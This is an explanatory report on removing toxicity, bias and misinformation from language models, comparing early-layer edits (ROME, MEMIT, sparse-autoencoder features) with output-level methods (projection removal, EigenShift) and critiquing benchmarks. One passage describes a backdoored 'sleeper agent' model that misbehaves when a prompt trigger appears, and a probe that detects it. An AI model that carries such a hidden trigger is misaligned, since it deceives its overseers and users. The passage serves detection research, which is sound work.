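# Removing Bias, Toxicity and Misinformation from Language Models: Early Layers or the Output?

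## How a language model forms an answer and where a concept can be removed

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Software then picks one, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer passage. Developers train these models on huge collections of human writing, much of it from the web, and the models learn unwanted habits along with useful ones. They can insult people, rely on stereotypes and repeat popular falsehoods. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, the openings of web sentences that an automatic scorer rated as harmless, and had each model continue every opening 25 times. For 44 to 60% of the openings, depending on the model, at least one of the 25 continuations was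 toxic.

In this literature, toxicity usually means rude or disrespectful language. Bias means a systematic tendency towards stereotypes about groups of people, and misinformation means false statements, especially widely believed ones. Engineers can act against all three at many points between the training text and the finished answer, but they disagree about which is best. Some want to remove an unwanted concept where it first forms, near the start of the model's computation, because they think removal is safest and most precise there. Others prefer to act on the output, or to keep the concept out of the model during training. To compare these positions, readers need to know something about how a model gets from its input to the next word.

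### From text to the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, several thousand long in a mid-sized model, and this list passes through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and Mistral-7B, an open model common in removal experiments, has 32. The first third of a stack counts as early, the second as middle and the last as late, so in Mistral-7B layer 5 is early and layer 30 is late.

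At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state, or activation. A layer changes the hidden state in two steps, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals. First, an attention block collects information from earlier positions in the text, so the hidden state for "she" in "the nurse said she was late" can include information from "nurse". Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the hidden state at each position separately, often adding stored facts.

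Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its result to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the rule for one layer is:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer makes two additions to the token's original list of numbers, so after layer 20 the hidden state is that list plus forty additions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is the reason depth matters for removal. What layer 5 adds stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. If an engineer removes something after layer 5 of 32, the remaining 27 layers compute with the altered sum, and any of them may add the missing part back. A removal after layer 32 can affect only the choice of the next token, although that token then becomes input for the next round.

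To choose the next token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary using the output matrix, a table with one row of weights for each token. It multiplies the final hidden state by a token's row, number by number, and adds up the products to get that token's score, called its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

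Researchers sometimes use the "logit lens", which applies the output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a 12-layer model in which the correct token enters the top 20 candidates at layer 6 but ranks first only at the final layer. They warn that middle layers may hold information in a form that the output matrix does not fit, so failing to find information at layer 6 this way is poor evidence that it is missing.

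### Concepts as directions

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A concept direction is a direction in that space along which a concept such as toxicity varies, so a hidden state that lies further along it contains more of the concept. One simple way to find such a direction is to run many toxic and many harmless texts through the model, average each group's hidden states at one layer, and subtract the harmless average from the toxic one. The strength of the concept in any new hidden state is then a single number, the state's projection onto the direction.

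The idea that models represent concepts as directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version, that some concepts have a usable direction, but many counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts do. Some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. Even when one direction works, the model may also represent the same concept elsewhere in another way. And if a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as many researchers suspect, their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Subtracting toxicity would then also remove a little of the concepts whose directions overlap with it.

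A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept in hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies the hidden state by a learned list of weights, adds a constant, and converts the result into a prediction, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". The learned weights form a concept direction. High accuracy can mislead, because a flexible enough probe will find patterns in noise. Researchers therefore train the same probe again on random labels and measure the gap between the two accuracies.

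Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it. A stricter test removes the probe's direction from the hidden state and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. A change means the information mattered, but no change is inconclusive because the model may still hold a second copy that the removal missed.

### Six places to act

In the order in which they come up in a model's life and then in a single answer, the places for removal are these.

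1. The training data. Developers can filter the text before training, or train further on cleaner text. Gehman and colleagues continued the training of GPT-2 on non-toxic documents, and the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48 to 23%.
2. The weights of the finished model. Developers can fine-tune the whole model towards preferred answers, or use weight editing, a targeted and permanent change to a few weight matrices.
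3. The hidden states at a chosen layer, while the model runs. The weights stay as they are, and software alters the numbers in passing.
4. The final hidden state, after the last layer and before the output matrix.
5. The logits. Gehman and colleagues raised the scores of tokens that they had found to go with non-toxic text, which brought the 48% down to 39%. Setting the probability of every word on a list of profanities and slurs to zero brought it down only to 43%.
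6. The finished text. An external filter, which is a separate classifier, reads what the model has written and blocks or replaces it.

Gehman and colleagues also tried PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's hidden states during generation. It reached 17%, the lowest figure of all. But each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2, so they generated only 10 per opening instead of 25. A smaller batch is less likely to include something toxic, so the 17% makes PPLM look better than it would have with 25.

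Output-level removal means any removal at or after the final hidden state, including a change to the output matrix. Some papers define the term differently. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, contrast their method with "output-level" defences because it operates on a hidden state. Their method counts as output-level removal under this report's definition, because that hidden state is the final one and only the output matrix comes after it.

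A system can read a concept at one point and act on it at another. For example, a probe in a middle layer can trigger a filter on the finished text. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that would suit this arrangement. They tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe read the residual stream and distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC (a measure of how well a score separates two groups) above 99%, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Such a detector can work whether or not the model uses the direction that the probe found.

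Detecting a concept can also determine how strongly a system intervenes to remove it. In one variant of their method, Singh and colleagues put a classifier before the removal step, and the system intervened strongly only when the classifier predicted toxicity. On Mistral-7B, this variant reduced the average toxicity score from 50.4% to 28.6%. The version that always intervened at layer 32 of 32 reduced it to 31.4% and disturbed ordinary text more.

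A method can take a concept's direction from one layer and change the hidden states at others. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods of altering hidden states. One takes its direction from a single layer, then removes that direction at the input of every layer and from the output of every attention and MLP block. Another adds its vector only at the layer the vector came from, and only for tokens after the user's instruction. So a report that a method "uses layer 12" can mean that the direction came from layer 12, that the change happened there, or both.

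### Adding and subtracting a direction

Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state:

new h = h + av

Here h is the hidden state, v the concept direction, and a the strength. A positive a pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away. Projection removal subtracts only what is there:

new h = h − bPh

The term Ph is the part of h that lies along the concept direction, or along several directions if the concept needs more than one. The number b sets how much of this part is removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Singh and colleagues applied this formula to the final hidden state. To find the directions, they had the model continue 2,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, identified the tokens that made the continuations toxic, and computed which changes to the final hidden state would most raise the probability of those tokens. They chose b = 0.5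 for Mistral-7B. Larger values removed more toxicity, but from about 0.7 upward the model's predictions of ordinary text got sharply worse.

In a simplified example, the final hidden state has just two numbers, (3, 4), and the toxic direction is (1, 0), so only the first number represents toxicity. The vocabulary has two tokens, an insult with output weights (1, 0.2) and a neutral word with weights (0, 0.9). The insult scores 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 3.8 and the neutral word scores 3 × 0 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities, giving the insult a probability of 0.55.

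The part of the hidden state along the toxic direction is (3, 0). With b = 0.5, subtracting half of that part, (1.5, 0), changes the hidden state to (1.5, 4). The insult now scores 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3. The neutral word still scores 3.6 because it has no weight on the first number in the hidden state.

| Share removed (b) | Insult's logit | Neutral word's logit | Probability of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
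| 0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.06 |

The insult survives even complete removal, at 6%, because 0.8 of its score comes from the second number, which the projection leaves alone.

Steering with a = −1.5 would have given the same result here, since it also turns (3, 4) into (1.5, 4). The two formulas give different results for a harmless hidden state such as (0, 4). Projection removal leaves this state unchanged because it has no component along the toxic direction. Steering still subtracts 1.5 and produces (−1.5, 4), a state that the model might never reach on its own.

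Editing the output matrix can produce the same result. If an engineer halves the first weight in every row, the insult's row becomes (0.5, 0.2), and the untouched hidden state (3, 4) again yields 2.3 and 3.6. Singh and colleagues prove that every projection at the final hidden state matches some edit of the output matrix, though most edits match no projection. At the end of the stack, then, there is little difference between changing a hidden state and changing a weight. A change to the hidden state earlier in the stack would not leave the final scores at 2.3 and 3.6, because each later block would compute its own addition from the altered state.

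### How researchers measure the result

Researchers can learn little about a model from one probability in one context, so they use standard test sets, or benchmarks. All the common benchmarks have known faults, which affect how far readers can trust a reported improvement.

The usual benchmark for toxicity is RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each of four toxicity bands, and cut each sentence in half. The first half serves as the prompt, and the model writes the rest. Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rates the continuation between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as toxic. Researchers report how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, or the average score of the most toxic one.

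The weak point in these measurements is the scorer, which Jigsaw retrained without version numbers. A rescoring experiment in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) showed the effect. A later version of the service moved about 10,000 of the unchanged prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%, as Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues recount in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). A removal method scored in 2023 could therefore look better than one scored in 2020 only because the scorer had changed. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes on December 31, 2026, after which nobody can rescore the older results with it. Singh and colleagues used Detoxify, an open classifier, but its training data come from Jigsaw's public competitions, so its scores also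 reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

Two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, test for stereotypes by comparing sentences. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs that differ only in the group they mention, and researchers count how often the model gives the stereotypical version a higher probability. StereoSet offers three ways to fill a gap in a sentence. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) gives the example "Girls tend to be more *soft/determined/fish* than boys", where the last option tests whether the model gives meaningful sentences a higher probability than nonsense. Many items in both sets are flawed because they express no harmful stereotype or contrast groups that are not comparable. In *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), crowdworkers approved 80% of a sample of that benchmark's items and 62% of a sample from StereoSet. The comparison may favor CrowS-Pairs because it comes from the paper that introduced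 it, but even there one in five sampled items was not approved, so a shift of a few points after a concept is removed may not reflect a real change in bias.

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, consists of questions about short scenes. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) gives an example in which a girl finds her math class too easy while a boy fears failing. The question is who is bad at math, and the options are the boy, the girl and "undetermined". Other scenes leave out the facts needed to decide, so "undetermined" is correct. The bias score runs from −100, where every answer other than "undetermined" goes against the stereotype, to +100, where every such answer follows it.

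That score depends on how the question is asked. Merzlyakova and colleagues gave the math item to Llama-3.1-8B, which picked the girl from the list of options but wrote "Neither of them" in free text. Gemma-3-12B chose "undetermined" from the list but correctly named the boy in free text. A removal method tested only with multiple-choice questions may therefore have changed how the model handles lists of options. A model that answers "undetermined" to everything also gets a perfect bias score of 0, and only its accuracy on the scenes with a clear answer would reveal the problem.

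TruthfulQA is the usual test for falsehood. Its 817 questions concern common misconceptions, and in the current version the model chooses between a true answer and a tempting false one. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a simple classifier that never saw the questions. It used six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations, and picked the correct ones 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Negation was the most useful feature, since the true answer to a question about a myth is often some form of "no, it doesn't". An intervention that made a model more likely to choose negative answers could therefore raise its score without making it more truthful. Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 question pairs in which these cues barely help.

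Perplexity measures damage to fluency by how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, projection removal at layer 32 of 32 in Mistral-7B raised perplexity moderately, from 7.7 to 9.2. But they measured it on Wikipedia articles, as is common, and not on what the altered model writes when a toxic prompt triggers the removal. One of their sample completions, with a toxicity score of just 0.0007, ends "I'm a writer. I'm a writer. I'm a writer." The unaltered model also repeated itself like this on other prompts, so the removal may not be the cause. Perplexity on Wikipedia text cannot show whether it is, because it is not calculated on the model's own sentences.

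## The case for removing a concept where it first forms

The argument for early removal rests on the difference between storing knowledge and expressing it. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to connect the name with basketball and then turn that connection into the next word. The right answer would be a letter in a multiple-choice question and a French word in a question asked in French, but all these answers may draw on the same connection. If developers block only one form of the answer, a user can ask for another. Removing the connection should stop the model from giving the answer however the question is worded.

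Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, make this case for facts. They divide recall into a lookup stage, in which MLP layers add a subject's attributes to the residual stream, and an extraction stage, in which later components pick out the relevant attribute and format it as an answer. They expected edits at the lookup stage to be more robust, because an adversary could find another way to extract any knowledge left in the residual stream. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to identify an athlete's sport at successive layers and looked for the layers where accuracy rose rapidly. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they then trained only the MLPs in those layers so that the model would give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They report that these edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions, were harder to undo by retraining, and had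 fewer side effects than edits chosen by other methods.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) raise the same possibility for toxicity in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They ask whether developers could "eliminate undesirable regions, as opposed to bypassing them", and leave the question to future work.

The argument has four premises:

1. The concept has an identifiable origin, meaning particular layers or weights where the model first computes it.
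2. That origin lies upstream of the concept's many wordings, so all of them depend on it.
3. Removing the concept there removes everything that follows from it.
4. Little else in the model depends on the same origin.

The safety claim depends on premise 3, because the concept can still reach the output if a later layer holds a second copy of it or makes up for the missing part (an effect called self-repair). The precision claim depends on premise 4, because the less separate the target is from everything else, the less precise its removal will be.

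Premises 2 and 4 are hard to satisfy together. Every later layer can use what an early layer adds, so a single removal there could affect many wordings of a concept, but it could also disrupt many unrelated tasks. A model may use the same internal features to write an insult, to recognise one in a user's message, and to explain why it hurt someone. The argument holds only if a concept has an origin that serves every wording of it and hardly anything else, which may be true of some concepts but not others.

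### What preference training leaves in place

Much of the support for early removal comes from studies of the usual alternative, training the finished model to give better answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers collect pairs of continuations for the same prompt, one preferred over the other. Training then raises the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the other, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. The training signal depends only on the text, so the weights can change in any way that improves the text.

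To see what DPO changes inside a model, it helps to look more closely at the MLP block. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, each block contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two lists of weights, a key and a value. The block first multiplies the hidden state by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. A fixed function σ then turns each sum into an activation, leaving large positive sums almost unchanged and shrinking negative ones to nearly zero. Finally the block multiplies each value by its neuron's activation and adds the results to the residual stream:

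MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

The key kᵢ determines which hidden states h activate the neuron, and the neuron then adds the value vᵢ. This is why researchers describe MLP layers as key-value memories.

Lee and colleagues searched GPT-2 Medium for values that add toxicity. They trained a probe on the last layer's hidden states to separate toxic from harmless comments, and it was 94% accurate. They then looked for the values closest to the probe's direction. Several of these values, when multiplied by the output matrix, gave their highest scores to swear words and insults. The seven they list are in layers 12 to 19 of 24, so none is in the early third. A probe trained on the last layer may favour values from nearby layers, but the study offers no evidence that toxicity starts in the early layers.

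They then applied DPO, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. The weights hardly changed, and cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, stayed above 0.99 between the old and new versions of every parameter, including the toxic keys and values. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the hidden state so that it matched the toxic keys less well, which gave the toxic values smaller activations.

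The similarity figure is weak evidence by itself, since the same tiny changes were enough to halve the toxicity. More importantly, the toxic values are still in the model and would add the same content if a hidden state matched their keys again.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which tested whether lower activation of toxic neurons explains the whole improvement. In the original model, they set the activations of the 256 neurons whose value vectors lay closest to the toxic direction to their averages from the DPO-trained model. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

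The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less toxicity after DPO into four groups, by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. DPO lowered activations in the two groups whose vectors point towards toxicity and raised them in the other two. A negative activation reverses the vector's direction, so a neuron with an anti-toxic vector and a slightly negative activation adds a little toxicity, and raising its activation towards zero reduces that. Such neurons made up half of those sorted in GPT-2 Medium.

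Together the four groups contain 52 to 58% of each model's MLP neurons. When Yang and colleagues set all four groups to their post-DPO activations, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B. In the other two models, it fell 85 to 94% as much as under DPO. The remaining neurons had moved slightly towards toxicity during training.

So the explanation that DPO works mainly by quieting a few toxic neurons is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. The finding that the values survive almost unchanged still stands, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked". This supports one argument for early removal, that training on outputs leaves the source in place. But if half of a model's neurons take part in suppressing toxicity, toxicity itself may also be too widely spread to have a compact origin. The experiment does not settle whether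 it is, because it measured how DPO works and not the effect of deleting the toxic neurons outright.

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) decoded harmful content from the earlier layers of models whose final answers were safe.

### Rewriting stored facts: ROME and MEMIT

Evidence that training leaves the source in place does not show that developers can remove it. To do so, they need tools that act on the source, and the most direct ones edit facts in the weights.

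In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls a fact, using causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at the name's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. The MLP blocks in this region contributed much more to the recovery than the attention blocks did. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and return its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

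Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats W, the second weight matrix of one MLP, as a memory that maps a key k to a value Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME follows three steps.

1. Find the key. ROME runs the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random openings, and averages the activations inside the chosen MLP at the last token of the name. The result is k\*.
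2. Find the value. It searches for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that k\* returns v\*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The vector Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, v\* − Wk\*, divided by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. This scaling makes the new output for k\* exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. The change is zero for a key with no overlap and large for a key that resembles the Space Needle's, so facts about similar subjects are most at risk.

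Meng and colleagues tested for this kind of damage with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. They made 7,500 of these edits in GPT-2 XL, each separately. On reworded prompts, the new answer was more probable than the true one 96.4% of the time. On prompts about similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, the correct answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 87.9% on the reworded prompts but only 40.4% on the similar subjects.

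These results support premises 2 and 4, because one edit reached most rewordings and did little harm to neighbouring facts. But the edits work in only one direction. A model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. So even a simple fact has no single origin where one edit would change everything a person would count as the same fact.

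ROME is not always an early-layer method. In GPT-2 XL, its edits carried over best to rewordings when made at the 18th of 48 layers, just inside the middle third. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists the default for GPT-J, which has 28 layers, as layer 6, an early layer.

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8 of 28, all in the first third. MEMIT first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits one MLP at a time, so that each adds part of the change needed to reach that state. Layer 3 adds a sixth, layer 4 adds a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 supplies the remainder. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after each edit, because an edit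 at layer 3 alters what layer 4 receives.

After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the original on 88.6% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, it still favoured the correct answer 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5% before the edits. When Meng and colleagues made the same edits one after another with ROME, both figures were about 50%. MEMIT also deteriorates when edits are made in sequence. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J's performance on neighbouring facts declined continuously as MEMIT edits accumulated.

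Later users of MEMIT have continued to edit early layers. After trying sets of one to four layers, *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) settled on layers 4 and 5 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layers 2 to 4 of 28 in GPT-J. However, the search covered only early to middle layers, so it does not show how well late layers would have worked.

Of these tools, MEMIT comes closest to the early removal that the argument describes. It suits cases of misinformation where a developer can name the subject and supply the true answer. How it would handle toxicity or bias is less clear, since neither consists of a list of subjects with one wrong answer each.

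### Damping neurons that respond to toxicity

Tools against toxicity usually look for neurons or directions that go with toxic text in general. One such tool is AURA, from researchers at Apple and KU Leuven. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, gave a model 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments and recorded each neuron's strongest response to each comment. They then calculated how well that response alone separates the two groups, as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AURA multiplies the output of every neuron that does better than chance by

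α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its output, and one with 0.9 keeps 20%. Developers can build these factors into the weights, and the model then runs at its normal speed.

On Mistral-7B, AURA cut the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 38.0% to 17.3%, and raised perplexity from 6.2 to 7.0. In MPT-7B, another 32-layer model, AURA's damping raised perplexity by 0.34, whereas setting all the neurons that scored better than chance to zero drove it above 1,000. Damping randomly chosen neurons in the same model hurt perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, so the scores are a useful guide to which neurons matter for toxic text.

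On Mistral-7B, though, zeroing a carefully chosen number of neurons worked better than AURA. It brought the share of prompts down to 10.3%, with a smaller rise in perplexity. AURA's advantage is that it doesn't require a search for the right number of neurons in each new model.

Suau and colleagues also asked people to compare continuations from seven models with and without AURA. The annotators judged the AURA version less toxic in 35% of comparisons and more toxic in 14%, with the rest tied. They judged it less coherent in 32% and more coherent in 14%. This loss of coherence is larger than one might guess from the rises in perplexity, most of which were below one point.

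AURA is an internal method that reduces toxicity reasonably well by damping MLP neurons at every depth of the model. In Mistral-7B, it examines 1.05 million neurons across all 32 layers and damps about 239,000 of them, almost a quarter, many only slightly. Because it acts throughout the model, its success is not evidence for acting early, and the method does not depend on toxicity originating in a small part of the model.

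### Subtracting features found by a sparse autoencoder

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate them with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. They train it to rebuild a model's hidden state from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one concept that a person can name.

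Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used existing autoencoders to detoxify GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They passed a string of profane and derogatory terms through each autoencoder, noted which features responded most, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand, leaving three to eight per layer. They then tried two interventions, ablation and steering. Ablation sets a toxic feature to zero. Steering multiplies the feature's direction by a chosen strength and by the feature's largest recorded activation, then subtracts the result from the hidden state. They applied steering to every token, only to inputs that triggered a toxic feature, or only to the tokens that triggered it.

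Ablation tests removal at the source more directly than steering does, and it worked only moderately well. It lowered the toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma-2-2B, less than DPO did in either model. Steering lowered toxicity far more at high strengths, but at those strengths it probably subtracts more of the feature than the hidden state contains, so it does more than remove the feature. On this evidence, deleting the identified feature leaves much of the concept behind.

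In GPT-2 Small, steering every token at layer 5 of 12 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but this result is worth little because nearly all the output was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma-2-2B did much better. At a strength of 2.5, its toxicity score was 0.11, compared with the 0.488 that Yang and colleagues measured for the unaltered model using the same prompts and scorer. A sample of 250 continuations at that strength was about as fluent as without steering. Goyal and colleagues could not tell whether Gemma's size or the design of its autoencoder explained the difference.

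Scores on seven standard benchmarks changed little in either model, even at the highest intervention strength. For GPT-2 Small, the largest drop was about 6%, at a setting where the model could hardly write a coherent sentence. Steady benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that an intervention has done no damage.

The effect of steering also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. When Goyal and colleagues replaced Gemma's 16,000-feature autoencoder with one of 65,000 features, steering with the best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher on average. The larger dictionary had split toxicity into several narrower features. Subtracting these together closed most of the gap. But if the number of toxic features depends on the size of the dictionary, finding one toxic feature does not establish that the model has a single source of toxicity.

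None of these experiments took place in early layers. Goyal and colleagues chose one layer near the middle of each model and one towards the end: layers 5 and 10 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, and layers 10 and 20 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B.

They also reject full removal as a goal. They think a detoxified model should stop producing toxic language but keep its knowledge of such language, partly because erasing knowledge can create other safety risks. When they asked a steered chat version of Gemma-2-2B where a swear word came from and why racial slurs are harmful, it answered much as the unaltered model did, except that some of the offensive words were censored or garbled.

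## The case for acting at the output

Goyal and colleagues wanted a detoxified model to keep its knowledge of toxic language, and much of the work on output-level removal has the same aim. A model that helps moderators, explains slurs or summarises an abusive email has to recognise abuse. If developers change only how the model turns its final hidden state into words, they leave the computation that produces that state intact.

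Removing a concept at the output also means developers don't have to find where it originated. Toxicity may have entered the residual stream at one layer or at fifteen different layers, and later layers may have rebuilt it after an earlier removal. But it can influence the next word only through the final hidden state, and no later layer can undo a change made there.

Changes at the output are easy to test. For any hidden state, an engineer can calculate the old and new scores of every token, whereas the effect of an earlier edit depends on all the layers that follow. Output changes are also easy to reverse, by restoring one matrix or switching off a filter. That helps a developer whose filter blocks too much, but it equally helps anyone with a copy of the weights who wants to restore the toxic output. The case for acting at the output is therefore strongest for models that a company runs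 on its own servers.

The obvious weakness of changing next-token scores is that it works one token at a time. It can make a swear word less likely, but a false claim or a condescending remark may consist entirely of words that are harmless on their own. The model also still computes the unwanted concept and can express it in other words.

### Detecting toxicity and generating it

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Redefining Experts* that many internal methods confuse the parts of a model that respond to toxic text with the parts that cause the model to write it. AURA, for instance, selects neurons by how well their responses separate toxic comments from harmless ones while the model is only reading. Damping those neurons could therefore make the model worse at recognising insults without making it less likely to produce them.

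The two roles must partly overlap, since AURA's damping did reduce toxic output. But Shaik and colleagues show that most of the neurons AURA selects are poor detectors. In Llama-3.1, 18.6% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5, AURA's threshold, and only 7.1% were above 0.55. Whole layers did somewhat better. When the researchers sorted each layer's hidden states into two clusters and compared the clusters with the toxic and harmless labels, the average AUROC over four models was 0.63, against 0.55 for neurons. That is still poor, and a layer was always likely to beat a single neuron because it contains thousands of values.

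Shaik and colleagues found that in the models that generate text, detection was best roughly 60 to 80% of the way through the layers and got worse in the last few. They attribute this decline to the last layers specialising in choosing words. If they are right, developers can alter generation at the very end with little harm to detection.

They did not test whether an edited model still recognises toxicity. If a model's output matrix is separate from its table of input vectors, editing the output matrix does not change the hidden states for a given text, so a probe on those states would detect toxicity as well as before. It is less certain whether the model could still state its judgement, because its written answer has to pass through the edited matrix.

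### Editing the output matrix

EigenShift, the method that Shaik and colleagues propose, changes only the output matrix W. In LLaMA-2 7B, W has 32,000 rows, and its 4,096 columns match the numbers in the final hidden state. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, splits it into three parts:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are 4,096 directions in the space of hidden states, all at right angles to each other. For each direction vᵢ, U contains a pattern of scores over the vocabulary, uᵢ, and Σ contains a number σᵢ that sets how strongly the direction affects the scores. For a final hidden state h, the model's logits are then a sum of 4,096 terms:

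logits = σ₁(v₁ · h)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · h)u₂ + …

EigenShift looks for the terms that favour toxic words and turns them down.

1. The model writes continuations, and a classifier marks the toxic tokens in them.
2. The researchers collect the final hidden states from which the model produced toxic tokens, and a second group from harmless text.
3. For each direction, they average vᵢ · h over each group and subtract the harmless average from the toxic one.
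4. They select the k directions with the largest differences.
5. They multiply the σᵢ of each selected direction by a factor α below 1 and put the matrix back together.

The hidden states in step 2 come from just before the model writes a toxic word, so the selection is based on how the model generates toxic text rather than how it reads it. However, the ranking in step 4 is flawed as written. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, because reversing both vᵢ and uᵢ leaves W unchanged. Reversing them also flips the sign of the difference computed in step 3, so a direction closely tied to toxicity could end up at the bottom of the list.

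Setting σᵢ to zero is equivalent to removing vᵢ from the final hidden state, so EigenShift closely resembles the last-layer projection that Singh and colleagues tested. However, EigenShift can act only on the directions that the decomposition produces, and there may be none that closely matches toxicity.

Shaik and colleagues compared EigenShift with their own implementation of AURA on RealToxicityPrompts.

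| Model | Toxicity, unaltered | With AURA | With EigenShift | Perplexity, unaltered | With AURA | With EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 11.1% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 6.2 | 19.3 | 9.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| MPT-7B | 11.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 6.8 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 9.0 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.8% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 22.1 | 20.6 | 22.0 |

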